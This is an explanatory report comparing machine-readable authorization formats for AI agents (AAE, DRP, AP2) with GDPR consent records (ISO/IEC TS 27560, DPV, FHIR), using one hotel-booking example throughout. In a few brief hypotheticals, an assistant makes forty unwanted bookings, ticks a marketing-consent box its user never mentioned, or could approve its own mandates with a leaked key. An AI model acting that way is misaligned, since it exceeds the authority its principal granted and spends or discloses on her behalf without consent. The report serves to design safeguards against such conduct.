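# Machine-Readable Consent and Authorization Records for AI Agents

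## What an authorization record is

An authorization record is structured data that specifies what an AI agent may do, for whom, under which conditions and for how long. An agent here is an AI system that acts for a person or an organization (its principal), often without approval of each action. The record lets a second computer, such as a hotel's booking system, check the agent's request against it and accept or refuse without interpreting prose. This computer is called the verifier or, in some drafts, the relying party. Most permissions are not yet recorded this way. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, lists their usual forms: a chat message, a consent checkbox or a terms-of-service agreement.

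On Monday, 7 December 2026, Ana is in New York and tells her assistant, "Book me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference, no more than €400, by Friday."

A human assistant who knew Ana could probably act on that instruction, but software that has to accept or refuse a particular charge needs more detail. Three nights at €180 come to €540, which is fine if €400 is the limit per night but too much if it is the limit for the whole stay. The limit may or may not include tax and breakfast. "Book" is also ambiguous. Some hotels hold a room and charge on arrival, while others charge the full price immediately and keep it if the guest cancels, and it is not obvious that Ana has asked the assistant to spend her money this week. Friday 11 December ends in Lisbon five hours before it ends in New York, so a booking made at 8 p.m. New York time would meet the deadline by Ana's clock but be an hour late by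 the hotel's. Ana might instead mean that she needs the room by Friday, in which case the instruction sets no deadline for the booking. It also doesn't identify the conference, its dates or the card to charge.

This instruction works between people who can ask each other questions. But the booking system cannot ask Ana anything, and it cannot inspect how the agent sending the request interpreted her words. Someone still has to decide the answers to the open questions when the permission is written as data, but the format can require those answers before the agent acts and record them where others can check them.

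Besides being ambiguous, a chat message is weak evidence in a dispute. The operator, the company that builds or runs the assistant and gives it its standing instructions, sits between Ana and the hotel. If the assistant books the €540 stay and Ana objects, the only account of what she allowed is in the logs of the operator, which is a party to the dispute. Nelson calls this the repudiation problem, and adds that an operator can also change its instructions to the agent after the user has agreed, and nothing in the usual set-up would reveal the change. A regulator investigating later would have to rely on the same logs.

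These defects need separate remedies. An unforgeable signature on Ana's chat message would prove what she wrote, but people could still dispute what she meant. A neatly structured file that the operator can quietly edit is clear, but it doesn't prove what she authorized.

### Consent, authorization, credential, policy, log

People use several neighbouring words for what Ana has done, and the differences matter once a machine is doing the checking.

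Consent is Ana's act of agreeing, which can exist with nothing written down. (Privacy law has its own records of consent, which concern the use of personal data.) Authorization is the authority her agreement creates for the assistant to do something in her name that it could not do before. Consent does not always create that authority. If Ana is travelling on her employer's card and the employer allows her €250 a night, she can agree to a €400 room, but her agreement creates no authority to spend the other €150.

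A credential is what an agent presents to a system to show who it is or what it holds. MolTrust's *The Agent Authorization Envelope. AAE* (2026), a vendor's post, points out that an identifier establishes which agent this is, and an ordinary credential establishes that some organization issued it something, but neither establishes whether the agent may make this purchase now. In the Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE), the draft format the post promotes, the authorization record is itself a signed credential, so one file does both jobs. The distinction still matters because if Ana changes her mind on Wednesday, the agent loses its authority but still has the file in storage with its signature intact.

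A policy is a general rule, like the employer's €250 limit, which applies to every employee and mentions no particular trip. A log is a list of what happened. The assistant's log may contain a hotel booking at 14:10 on Thursday for €540, which is good evidence that the booking took place but no evidence that Ana had allowed it. Nelson's protocol uses a log for a different purpose. Before the agent starts work, the user's signed permission goes into an append-only log, where people can add entries but not remove them.

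### Creating authority, or giving evidence of it

Some records are the source of an agent's authority, while others only document authority that came from elsewhere. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) helps to separate them by defining a mandate as, at minimum, a record that is created by the principal's own act of authorization, gives rise to the agent's behavior on the principal's behalf, and can be revoked by the principal. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so this is a proposal about how to use the word. The definition is useful partly because Ferreira applies it to a simple case. A thermostat's setpoint is a mandate because the person who sets it gives the device its task and can change or clear it at will. A configuration that only tunes a service the system already provides does not qualify, so a saved preference for quiet rooms in Ana's profile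 is not a mandate unless she recorded it as part of giving the assistant a task.

What hangs on the difference shows up when the record and the person disagree. Say the operator's software turns Ana's message into a file with a ceiling of €400 per night and stores it, and Ana had meant €400 for the stay. If her message was the source of the authority, the file is evidence of it, and mistaken evidence; the agent had no business booking at €540. Now change one thing. Ana sees the file's contents on a screen, reads "€400 per night" and approves. On Ferreira's definition that file is the mandate, and the booking falls within it, whatever she had in mind. (What a court would make of either file is another matter.)

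Users may find one consequence of this definition irritating. On Wednesday Ana types, "Fine, go up to €450." Ferreira holds that an instruction cannot broaden the mandate. The principal can amend the mandate only through the same act of authorization that created the record, so if Ana approved the original on a confirmation screen, a chat message is not enough. The inconvenience seems justified, because otherwise anyone who managed to get text into the conversation could raise the ceiling.

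Nor does a correct record guarantee correct behavior. Ferreira writes the step from the mandate *J* to the agent's working state as

*J* → (*I*, *φ*, *ρ*)

where *I* stands for the intentions the agent is committed to, *φ* for the constraints on what it may do, and *ρ* for a profile of what matters and how much. "Take care of my travel" might become an intention to monitor and book trips, a spending cap together with a ban on unconfirmed bookings, and a weight on punctuality. Ferreira counts this translation among the first places where delegation can fail, because everything the agent does later inherits the error. It is also a good reason for the hotel to check the record itself instead of trusting the agent's internal version of it.

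### JSON, hashes, signatures and tokens

Nearly all of the formats proposed for agents rest on the same few tools.

JSON is a plain-text way of writing data as named fields with values. A fragment of Ana's permission, in the field names that Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, defines, could look like this, with several required fields left out:

```json
{
  "mandate": { "actions": ["read", "book"] },
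  "constraints": {
    "max_transaction_value": { "value": 400, "currency": "EUR" }
  },
  "validity": { "not_after": "2026-12-12T05:00:00Z" }
}
```

Even these few fields contain decisions that Ana never stated. Kroehl's travel example lists "read", "book" and "pay" as separate actions, so leaving out "pay" resolves one of the questions about her sentence, if the hotel uses the words in the same way. The end time falls on Saturday because the draft requires times in UTC, and midnight at the end of Friday in New York is 5 a.m. on Saturday in UTC. The €400 is the maximum for any single transaction, which is neither of the two readings that a person would think of first.

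A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common function SHA-256 turns any input into a value of 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing the 400 to 401 produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. In Nelson's protocol, the permission contains a hash of the operator's instructions as they stood when the user signed. If the operator rewrites them on Wednesday, anyone who recomputes the hash will find that it no longer matches. A mismatch doesn't show whether the change matters, however, because an extra space alters the hash as completely as an extra zero on the price.

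A digital signature also identifies who signed the record. The signer uses a private key to sign an exact sequence of bytes, and anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can confirm that the signature fits those bytes. In AAE, the signer is the issuer, typically a trust registry or the principal. Nelson insists that the original permission be signed with the user's own key, so that the operator is not the only witness.

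A token is a string that software sends with a request to show that it has access. OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one application access to their account at another without sharing a password, uses tokens and expresses permissions as text labels called scopes. Kroehl objects that each issuer defines its own labels and that the labels have no meaning a machine could evaluate for an agent's mandate. A label such as "bookings" has no field for a price. The signed AAE file is also formatted like a token, as three encoded strings (header, content, signature) separated by dots.

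### What Singapore asks of an agent's authority

For an official statement of what an agent's authorization should look like, the clearest text comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It published version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The authority addresses organizations that deploy agents, and offers these points as best practice for the interim, while better identity systems for agents are still under development:

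- Authorizations should generally be scoped, meaning that they cover a defined set of actions and resources.
- They should run for a limited time or a single session.
- They should be non-transferable.
- By default they should give the agent the least privilege it needs, with an explicit path for escalation when it needs more.
- As a rule of thumb, a person should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than the person has.
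- Organizations should clearly record such delegations of authority.

The list covers much of Ana's case. The assistant gets authority over one hotel booking and none over her flights, the authority ends on Friday, the assistant cannot pass it to another agent, and the employer's €250 limit caps whatever she grants. The list does not help determine whether €400 is per night. It describes the properties of a good authorization and leaves the record's content and format for others to specify.

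IMDA's framework also recommends deterministic limits over non-deterministic ones, which is a reason to have a machine check the record. Under this advice, an organization should block the agent from calling a tool rather than rely on a prompt telling it not to. A €400 ceiling in a record that the payment system checks holds even when the model has misunderstood, whereas the same ceiling in the assistant's prompt depends on the model following it.

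The framework also describes two weaknesses of existing systems. Their scopes tend to be fixed in advance, whereas agents need permissions that change with context and risk. Their logins are designed for one person, which fits poorly when an agent serves several people or starts other agents.

Kroehl cites the passage on authorization as independent support for AAE because the format's blocks match the recommendations. He also points to a case study in the same framework, from a company called Terminal 3. Before each cycle of work, a person issues the agent a "Verifiable Credential of Intent" that lists the accessible records, the constraints and a maximum amount. The format does match the recommendations, but requirements this general would fit many formats, so they lend little support to any one of them.

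### Four specifications and their standing

Many formats are in circulation, and four of them between them cover most of the design choices.

The Agent Authorization Envelope, by Lars Kersten Kroehl of CryptoKRI GmbH, divides a permission into a mandate (what the agent may do), constraints and a validity period. Kroehl says it derives from a system in production since March 2026. He uploaded the current version, -02, on 6 September 2026, according to *I-D Action* (2026), an announcement from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

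Ryan Nelson of Authproof wrote the Delegation Receipt Protocol (DRP), and Authproof also runs a hosted service for it. The user signs a "receipt" that contains the permitted and forbidden actions, a time window and the hash of the operator's instructions. The receipt goes into the log before the agent gets control. The current version, -10, dates from June 2026 and expires on 15 December.

Both documents are individual Internet-Drafts, not adopted standards. Anyone may upload a draft, it is valid for six months at most, and each carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. According to its document history, Kroehl's draft entered the Independent Submission stream, a route to publication outside the IETF's consensus process, in May 2026 and has belonged to no stream since 24 July. Nelson presents his protocol as his own proposal in a message to an IETF mailing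 list, *Individual Submission — draft-nelson-agent-delegation-receipts*.

Large companies back the other two. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025, and it has since reached version 0.2. AP2 has a checkout mandate for what the user is buying and a payment mandate for how they are paying. Each can be open, setting limits on a future purchase, or closed, covering one finished transaction. Ana's sentence would become a pair of open mandates, and the eventual booking would become a pair of closed ones.

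Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, introduced it on 5 March 2026 and released the specification openly. In a product announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized, which consumers, merchants and card issuers can all rely on (Fourez, 2026).

Google and Mastercard have contributed both specifications to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. On 28 April, the alliance announced that it would draw on them for standards on agent-initiated commerce (FIDO Alliance, 2026). FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes them as initial contributions that its payments working group will evaluate and develop further, so they are not FIDO standards yet.

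Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 covers how intent is created and shared, while Verifiable Intent covers how it is proven. This division only loosely matches the distinction between creating authority and giving evidence of it, because AP2's mandates are also signed objects and its designers also promise proof of the user's intent.

In September 2026 EMVCo, the technical body responsible for the EMV payment card specifications, published a draft framework that was open for comment until the end of that month. It proposes shared "Intent Services" where the parties to a payment can register and look up what a consumer authorized, as a complement to signed records such as Verifiable Intent. According to the draft, the parties need to know what the agent has already spent when they handle recurring purchases or a cumulative budget, and a signed record can't include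 purchases made after it was signed.

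## Records of consent to data processing

A consent record documents that a person agreed to a stated use of their personal data. Organizations that collect such data have been working on machine-readable consent records since the mid-2010s, whereas mandates for shopping agents date from 2025. Designers of agent formats can borrow a good deal from these records, although Ana's assistant needs a different kind of permission.

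### What the GDPR requires

European law created much of the demand for these records. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The regulation calls the person the data is about the "data subject" and the organization that decides why and how to use the data the "controller". Article 7(1) requires a controller that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the data subject consented.

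Suppose Ana checks into the Lisbon hotel on 14 December and the receptionist asks whether the hotel may e-mail her offers. If she complains in the spring about those e-mails, the burden is on the hotel to prove that she agreed to them.

The definition of consent is also fairly demanding. Article 4(11) requires a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. A sentence such as "we use your data to improve your experience" would probably fail because it is not specific enough. *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* (Pandit, Lindquist and Krog, 2024) concludes from Article 7(1) and Recital 42, one of the regulation's explanatory paragraphs, that the controller's records must at least identify the controller and the purposes.

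Article 7(3) lets Ana withdraw her consent at any time. Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was, and it does not make earlier processing unlawful. If she agrees on 14 December, receives an offer on 10 January and withdraws on 1 February, the January e-mail was lawful, but the hotel can only show this if it has kept a dated history of her answers instead of overwriting "yes" with "no" in a database column.

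Even a complete history of consent doesn't settle whether the consent was legally valid. Pandit and colleagues point out that a consent record is not enough by itself to determine this, even if it links to the notice the person saw. The record would be the same whether the receptionist told Ana that she had to agree to get her key or gave her a free choice.

### From the consent receipt to ISO/IEC TS 27560

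The first widely known format, the consent receipt, came from the Kantara Initiative, an industry association for digital identity. Its *Resources (Downloads, Links etc.)* traces the idea to a 2012 paper that urged standards organizations to fix online privacy notices. A draft of a "minimum viable" consent receipt followed in October 2014, and the first published specification in June 2017.

*Consent Receipt Specification* (Lizar and Turner, 2017) compares its receipt to a shop receipt, since the person who consents should leave with a record, as a customer does. It requires a human-readable version and makes the JSON version optional, so the format was not primarily meant for machines. The mandatory fields include the time, how the organization obtained consent, the controller and its contact details, the categories of data and of purpose, and the conditions for ending the consent. The receipt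 also links to the privacy policy in force at the time. If the policy changes, the link should keep pointing to the old text until there is evidence that the person has agreed to the new one. That depends on the controller's good behavior, because the format has no field for a hash of the policy.

Version 1.1 of Kantara's consent receipt specification appeared in February 2018. According to Kantara Initiative's *ANCR*, it became an annex to ISO/IEC 29184, the 2020 standard on privacy notices, and ISO/IEC TS 27560 incorporated more of the work in August 2023. Lizar and Turner specify that a Kantara receipt goes from the controller to the person, although Pandit and colleagues write that it goes from the person to the controller.

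ISO/IEC TS 27560, *Privacy technologies* (2023), is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. Its term "PII principal" (PII stands for personally identifiable information) means only the individual whom the data concerns, not someone who has an agent.

A record that follows the specification starts with a header containing an identifier for the record, the version of the schema needed to interpret it and an identifier for the person. A Kantara Initiative working group objected in *ISO/IEC 27560 WD5 Consent Record Information Structure Contribution* that a working draft exposed the person's identifier unnecessarily. The published text advises organizations to consider pseudonyms. If someone consents without identifying themselves, the organization generates a new identifier for that record alone.

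The party fields give names, addresses and contact details for the controller and anyone else involved. Another field refers to the privacy notice in force when the person agreed, and the organization must separately keep the version it presented. The record must also state which language the notice was in, which could matter if the person later says they were shown only a Portuguese version.

The record organizes most of its remaining content by purpose, listing for each one the data categories, storage locations, third parties that will receive the data, retention period and withdrawal method. The withdrawal field is mandatory, but filling it in doesn't establish that withdrawing is easy. A hotel that obtained consent with one tap could require withdrawal by post, and its record would be complete even though the practice violates Article 7(3).

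Finally, the record contains events. Each has a time, a type of consent (such as explicit or implied), a state (such as given or withdrawn), the party that expressed it, and how long the consent is valid. This validity period is separate from the retention period. Ana's consent to receive offers might last two years even if the hotel deletes her address after six months.

The ISO/IEC specification allows an organization to put several purposes into one record, and the recorded event then applies to all of them. If the hotel uses a single record for its own offers and for passing Ana's address to an airline, she cannot withdraw from the second use and keep the first unless the hotel reorganizes its records. The specification does not recommend either combined or separate records, but separate ones seem clearly better because the GDPR requires consent to be specific.

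A hotel could also fill in every mandatory field in TS 27560 and still lack information that the GDPR requires it to keep. In *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV*, Pandit, Krog and Lindquist (2024) compare the standard with the GDPR field by field. They find that the legal basis, the source of the data and the authority that receives complaints are optional in TS 27560 but mandatory under the GDPR, though the law does not always require them in the consent record itself. Their guide therefore defines a GDPR profile, a stricter version of the same schema.

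### Record and receipt

The controller keeps the record and gives the person the receipt. TS 27560 has only two mandatory receipt-specific fields, an identifier and a schema version. The controller decides whether the rest of the receipt is a full copy of the record, an extract from it or just a reference to it.

Ana has good reason to want the full copy. ISO/IEC require enough information for her to explain the context of a complaint to a regulator even if the controller's record has disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with such a short list of mandatory fields. They also acknowledge that a person with a minimal receipt has to trust the controller to preserve the original. Protection against alteration is optional for receipts. An unsigned receipt that repeats what the hotel's database contained that day is better than nothing, but the hotel can deny having issued it. Nelson describes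 much the same repudiation problem for the logs of an agent's operator.

### The revision under way in 2026

ISO and IEC are already replacing the 2023 edition. The German standards body DIN gives 3 April 2025 as the start of the revision on its project page, *Privacy technologies*. A year later, the independent tracker ISO27001security reported in *ISO/IEC TS 27560* that a second committee draft had a wider scope and a new title, "Structure of personally identifiable information (PII) processing records". It expects the revision to become a full international standard. In *Structure of Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Processing Records*, the Serbian standards body ISS lists 6 June 2026 as the close of voting and comments on that draft. StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies* still listed the revision as under development in July.

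The new title no longer includes the word "consent", which suggests that the next edition will also cover processing on other legal grounds. However, the scope statement on the Serbian page still mentions only consent, and a committee draft can change substantially before publication. The 2023 edition is still the published text, and ISO has offered it for free since 2025.

### A shared vocabulary for purposes

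TS 27560 requires a consent record to state a purpose but doesn't prescribe the wording. One hotel could write "marketing" and another "keeping you informed about our offers", and software would have no way to identify these as the same purpose.

The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) replaces such phrases with defined terms, each with its own web identifier. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains it, but it is not a W3C standard. The terms form a hierarchy. Targeted advertising is a kind of personalized advertising, which is a kind of advertising, which is a kind of marketing. A program that uses the hierarchy can infer that a person who refused all marketing has also refused targeted advertising, even though nobody recorded that refusal separately.

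Here is Ana's consent to the hotel's offers in DPV terms, shortened to a few of the mandatory fields:

```json
{
  "@type": "dpv:ConsentRecord",
  "dct:identifier": "record-8841",
  "dpv:hasDataSubject": "guest-5127",
  "dpv:hasProcess": {
    "dpv:hasPurpose": "dpv:DirectMarketing",
    "dpv:hasPersonalData": "pd:EmailAddress",
    "dpv:hasDataController": "ex:LisbonHotel",
    "dpv:hasNotice": "ex:notice-v4"
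  },
  "dpv:hasConsentStatus": "event-2",
  "dct:provenance": [
    { "@id": "event-2", "@type": "dpv:ConsentWithdrawn",
      "dct:date": "2027-02-01" },
    { "@id": "event-1", "@type": "dpv:ConsentGiven",
      "dct:date": "2026-12-14" }
  ]
}
```

The prefix "dpv" marks terms from the vocabulary, "pd" marks terms from its extension for personal data, "dct" marks terms from an older vocabulary for describing documents, and "ex" marks invented examples. The hotel's mailing software follows the status field to the second event and stops sending. A regulator asking about the e-mail of 10 January can still find the first event.

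The pointer from the status to an event solves a problem that Pandit and colleagues document in their guide. People can give consent, withdraw it and give it again, so software can't read the current state directly from a bare list of events. In September 2023, their group considered three solutions: recording the current state without a link to its cause, nesting the older events inside the newest, or naming the event that produced the current state. The group preferred the last, which requires only an identifier for each event.

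The hierarchy is less helpful when somebody has agreed to a broad term. If the record contained "Marketing" instead of "DirectMarketing", software would conclude that Ana had also agreed to targeted advertising. That inference is correct within the vocabulary, but she was only asked about e-mailed offers, and consent this broad may not be specific enough for the GDPR. The person who maps the hotel's question to a term therefore has to pick the narrowest one that fits. (Whether a computer can check that an e-mail really serves the recorded purpose is a harder problem.)

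### FHIR Consent, a record that software can enforce

Health care has a consent format that software can also use to decide whether to release data. It is part of FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organization HL7 for exchanging health records. FHIR defines a type of record, or "resource", for each kind of information, and one of these is Consent.

In release 5 of FHIR, from 2023, a computable Consent starts from a base decision, either "permit" or "deny". Exceptions called provisions follow. Each can specify the people or organizations it concerns, the actions, the purposes, the kinds of data and a period, and it can contain further exceptions of its own. The software reads an exception as the reverse of the decision one level up. (In release 4, which many health systems still run, each exception carries its own "permit" or "deny".)

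Suppose that Ana breaks her wrist in Lisbon, and a clinic there asks for her records from New York. She is willing to share them for her treatment until the end of January, but not her psychiatric notes. With the references to code lists left out, her consent would look like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Consent",
  "status": "active",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/ana" },
  "decision": "deny",
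  "provision": [{
    "period": { "start": "2026-12-14", "end": "2027-01-31" },
    "actor": [{ "reference": {
      "reference": "Organization/lisbon-clinic" } }],
    "action": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "access" }] }],
    "purpose": [{ "code": "TREAT" }],
    "provision": [{ "securityLabel": [{ "code": "PSY" }] }]
  }]
}
```

On 15 December the clinic asks for her old X-rays in order to treat her. The base decision is to deny, but the request matches the exception's clinic, action (access), purpose (treatment) and period, so the New York system releases the X-rays. When the clinic asks for everything in her file, the system withholds the notes labelled "PSY", the code for psychiatric information, because the inner exception applies to them. The system also denies a research project's request for the X-rays, because the purpose doesn't match, and a treatment request on 10 February, because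 the period has ended.

The computer can reach these results without interpreting prose, but it relies on people to label the records and on the clinic to state its purpose accurately. If nobody in New York labelled a psychiatric letter, the system will release it as an ordinary document. FHIR also allows a Consent that contains only a scanned form, which an access-control system can't interpret.

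### Why consent to data use is not authority to act

When Ana's assistant sends a booking request to the hotel's system, a consent record would not show that she authorized the booking. *Consent Receipt Specification* (Lizar and Turner, 2018) does describe a consent receipt as a record of authority that a person grants to a controller, but this is authority to process her data, and the controller uses it in its own name. If the hotel e-mails Ana an offer, for example, the hotel is acting for itself. When her assistant makes a booking with a third party, it acts in her name, and she owes the money.

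The table takes what the booking system needs to know and sets it against the fields of TS 27560.

| What the hotel needs to know | Nearest field in TS 27560 | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Which permission this is | Record identifier, schema version | Yes |
| Who gave it | Identifier for the person | Partly; a hotel cannot resolve another organization's pseudonym |
| Who may act | Parties and their roles | Partly; the usual roles are those of data-protection law |
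| What the agent may do | Processing method | No; it covers operations on data, not "book" or "pay" |
| Up to what price | None | Missing |
| How many times | None | Missing |
| Until when | Validity duration | Yes |
| Whether the agent may pass the authority on | Third-party recipients | No; it lists who may receive the data |
| What Ana saw when she agreed | Notice, language, time of the event | Yes |
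| Whether she has withdrawn | Event state, withdrawal method | Partly; the state is in the controller's own files |

The two missing limits reflect what each permission is for. Ana's consent to receive offers can cover any number of e-mails over two years, but her permission to book a room should end after one booking. Otherwise an assistant that gets no reply and tries again could reserve two rooms, each under €400 and within the deadline.

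TS 27560 allows extensions, so an organization could add a price field, but older software might ignore it. Lizar and Turner advise any system that receives a consent receipt to ignore extra fields it doesn't recognize. That is sensible when the extra field is a second phone number for the privacy officer, but dangerous when it is a maximum price, because the hotel would then treat a limited permission as an unlimited one.

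These records don't properly support onward delegation either. In the Kantara format, the "On Behalf" field means that someone is acting for the controller or its processor, not for the person. Kantara Initiative's *CR v1.2 Framework* lists delegation among the topics still to be addressed. Of these formats, DPV comes closest to representing an agent, since it can represent a parent who consents for a child, as Pandit and colleagues note. Such a record identifies the representative, but the fields in their guide don't cover limits on what the representative may agree to or whether someone else may take over.

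Consent records and agent authorizations also differ in who reads them. The hotel that relies on Ana's consent to marketing also writes the record, stores it and looks it up. It can therefore use any schema it documents, and ISO/IEC could reasonably leave out a protocol for exchanging records. Ana's authorization has to work with a hotel that she has not chosen yet and that has never dealt with her assistant's operator. That hotel needs to understand the fields without reading the operator's documentation, and to learn of a withdrawal made elsewhere. Pandit and colleagues sketch an arrangement closer to this, in which the person starts the process from a digital wallet, sets the limits of the consent and gives the organization a signed receipt. This is the right direction for agents, although the permission still covers only data.

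FHIR's structure is more useful for the assistant than its content. A default of "deny" with exceptions for a named actor, action, purpose and period would work well, and nested provisions could express "any hotel in Lisbon except this one". But FHIR's standard list of actions covers things done to information, such as collecting, accessing and disclosing it, and the provisions have no field for a sum of money.

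The assistant often needs both kinds of permission in the same transaction. To book a room, it has to give the hotel Ana's name and card number, so her authorization must cover that disclosure. Data-protection law governs what the hotel may do with the data afterwards, and the legal ground for processing it to make the booking will usually be the contract rather than consent.

Ana told the assistant to book a hotel but didn't mention the "Send me offers" box on the booking form. If the assistant ticks it anyway, the hotel's consent record will contain the right notice, the right time and the state "given", even though the GDPR defines consent as an indication of the data subject's own wishes and Ana has expressed no wish about offers. TS 27560 requires the record to identify the party that expressed the consent. The hotel could enter the assistant there, but only if it knew that no human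 had filled in the form.

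## Who grants the authority and who receives it

The hotel can tell Ana's choices from her assistant's only if the booking request identifies both. Such a request involves five roles: the principal (Ana), the operator, the agent (her assistant), the verifier (the hotel's booking system) and the issuer, which signs the record. One company can have several of these roles. For example, an operator that signs records for its customers is also their issuer.

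The drafts differ on which parties the record must name. The table compares Kroehl's AAE and Nelson's DRP with the model in AP2's *Agent Authorization*.

| Party | AAE | DRP | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | `principal_did`, recommended | `publicKey`, required | Holder of a user credential; no field in the example that an agent provider signs |
| Issuer | `issuer`, required | The principal | `iss` |
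| Operator | No field | Hash of its instructions | `iss`, if the provider signs |
| Agent | `credentialSubject.id`, required | No field | Key in `cnf`, required in open mandates |
| Verifier | List of permitted domains, optional | No field | List of permitted merchants, optional |

A DRP receipt names neither the assistant nor the hotel. Nelson designed it for disputes between a user and an operator, for which Ana's key and the operator's instructions may be enough. But a hotel can't tell from the receipt whether the program presenting it is the one Ana chose.

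AAE uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs), each of which leads to a document listing its holder's public keys. The draft requires a DID for the agent but only recommends one for the principal, so a valid envelope may leave Ana out. Kroehl defines the principal as the human or organization that deploys the agent and is ultimately accountable for its actions. Ana is accountable for the booking, but the operator deployed the assistant, so some implementers could name Ana as the principal and others the operator. A hotel with an unpaid bill would then contact whichever one was named.

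Ana can't name the verifier on Monday because nobody has chosen a hotel yet, so AAE adds the verifier's identity when the agent presents the record. The hotel sends the agent a fresh random number, the hotel's identifier and the record's identifier, and the agent signs all three along with the time. A dishonest hotel gains nothing by forwarding the signed answer to a second hotel, since the answer contains the first hotel's identifier.

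### The human and the agent in one token

OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard for swapping one access token for another, shows why a record needs both names. Its tokens can carry a "sub" claim, for the subject whose authority is in use, and an "act" claim, for the actor who is using it:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://lisbon-hotel.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" }
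}
```

The "act" claim lets the hotel distinguish the assistant from Ana, an arrangement the standard calls delegation. Without the claim, the hotel would see only Ana, which the standard calls impersonation.

When people give an assistant their password, they let it impersonate them. If the assistant malfunctions and makes forty bookings overnight, the hotel's log shows forty bookings by Ana, and the only way to stop them is to lock her account. A token with the "act" claim names both Ana and the assistant, so the hotel can refuse the assistant and keep serving her. If the token named only the assistant, the hotel wouldn't know who owes the money or whether an employer's €250 limit applies.

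Proposals for authenticated delegation, such as the one South and colleagues published in January 2025, apply the same idea to AI agents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes such proposals as linking users, agents and permission scopes through identity protocols. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard OpenID Connect, published a whitepaper on agent identity in October 2025. Draft extensions to OpenID Connect would add claims for agents and chains of delegation, but an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine notes that organizations have not yet adopted any shared protocol for this.

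If the assistant passes the job to a specialist agent, token exchange can nest one "act" claim inside another, with the specialist named in the outermost claim. Under the standard, the inner names are for information only, and a verifier bases its decision on the current actor and the token's top-level claims. The nesting therefore records who passed the authority to whom, but doesn't prove that anyone narrowed it along the way.

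Nelson's more basic objection to OAuth's tokens is that both names can be correct while the operator still controls the grant that represents Ana's wishes.

### Who signs

Authority typically passes from the user to the operator, then to the agent, then to outside services. Nelson argues that at every step the user depends on the honesty and competence of whoever is in the middle. Under DRP, therefore, only Ana's private key can sign the original receipt, because an operator that could sign for her could also change what she had agreed to. The operator shows her its instructions with the proposed scope, prohibitions and time window, and she signs all of it together.

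This arrangement is demanding for Ana, who needs a key, though a passkey would do, and has to review instructions written for a language model. The hotel also can't tell from the receipt alone whether Ana signed it. The receipt contains her public key, but a valid signature shows only that the holder of the matching private key signed. Unless something else ties the key to Ana, an operator could generate a key pair and sign in her name. Kroehl writes that another kind of signed proof "establishes nothing" if it carries its own key, and the same reasoning applies here.

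AP2 offers two ways to give the hotel a key it can trust. In the "user credential" model, an issuer the hotel already trusts, perhaps Ana's bank, gives her a digital credential in advance. She approves the mandate on a trusted surface, which is a screen run by deterministic software instead of the agent, and that software signs the mandate with the credential's key. According to AP2, one credential can serve many agents, and the verifier needs no relationship with any of them.

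In the "trusted agent provider" model, the company behind the agent shows Ana the mandate and signs it with the company's key. This model is much easier to launch because nobody has to issue Ana a credential first. But each hotel has to decide whether to trust each provider. With forty providers on the market, each hotel would have forty decisions to make, and a new provider would have to gain every hotel's trust separately.

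AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, since an agent with the key could approve its own mandates. That protects Ana from a misbehaving model but not from the provider. If she disputes the €540 booking, the hotel has a record that she agreed, but it was signed by the provider, which is a party to the dispute.

AAE lets a trust registry sign the record. In support, Kroehl cites Singapore's framework, which recommends that a central system issue and track agents' identities. With a registry, hotels also need to know only one signer instead of forty. However, the signature shows only that the registry issued the record, and AAE's verification procedure does not require evidence that Ana agreed.

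Kroehl limits the registry's power after a refusal. If a verifier has denied a booking or put it on hold, only the principal or someone the record names for this purpose can approve it later. Being the registry does not by itself confer that authority. The rule is sensible, but it does little to restrain the registry as long as the same registry can issue the assistant a new envelope with a higher ceiling.

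AP2's user credential seems the best of these options for a hotel that has never heard of Ana's assistant. It keeps DRP's main benefit, a signature that the operator can't produce, and gives the hotel a reason to believe the key is Ana's. That main benefit disappears if the agent's provider also issues the credential, which AP2 allows.

### What makes it the same agent

On Tuesday, before the assistant has found a room, the operator replaces its model with a newer version. The agent that books the room on Wednesday may not be the one Ana authorized.

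AP2 and AAE both identify an agent through a key, so they treat it as the same agent as long as the operator keeps that key. A stranger can easily check the key by asking the agent to sign something on the spot. But the check reveals little about the software behind the key, because it will still succeed if the operator gives the key to a different model or copies it to ten machines.

Ana's account with the operator is an even more stable identifier because it stays the same when the key changes, but the hotel can't verify it without asking the operator. Tying the permission to one running program is much stricter. The Infosecurity Magazine piece calls for a delegation token that establishes which particular agent runtime received the authority. This could reveal that a key had been copied, but taken literally, it would also end Ana's permission every time the operator restarted a server.

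DRP has an optional "model commitment" field, which holds a hash of the model's identity and version, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and its runtime configuration. If the hash no longer matches when the agent acts, verification must fail, so the agent could not use Monday's receipt to make Wednesday's booking. Nelson distinguishes an update by the model's provider, after which the user can authorize again, from a malicious substitution, which the protocol always blocks.

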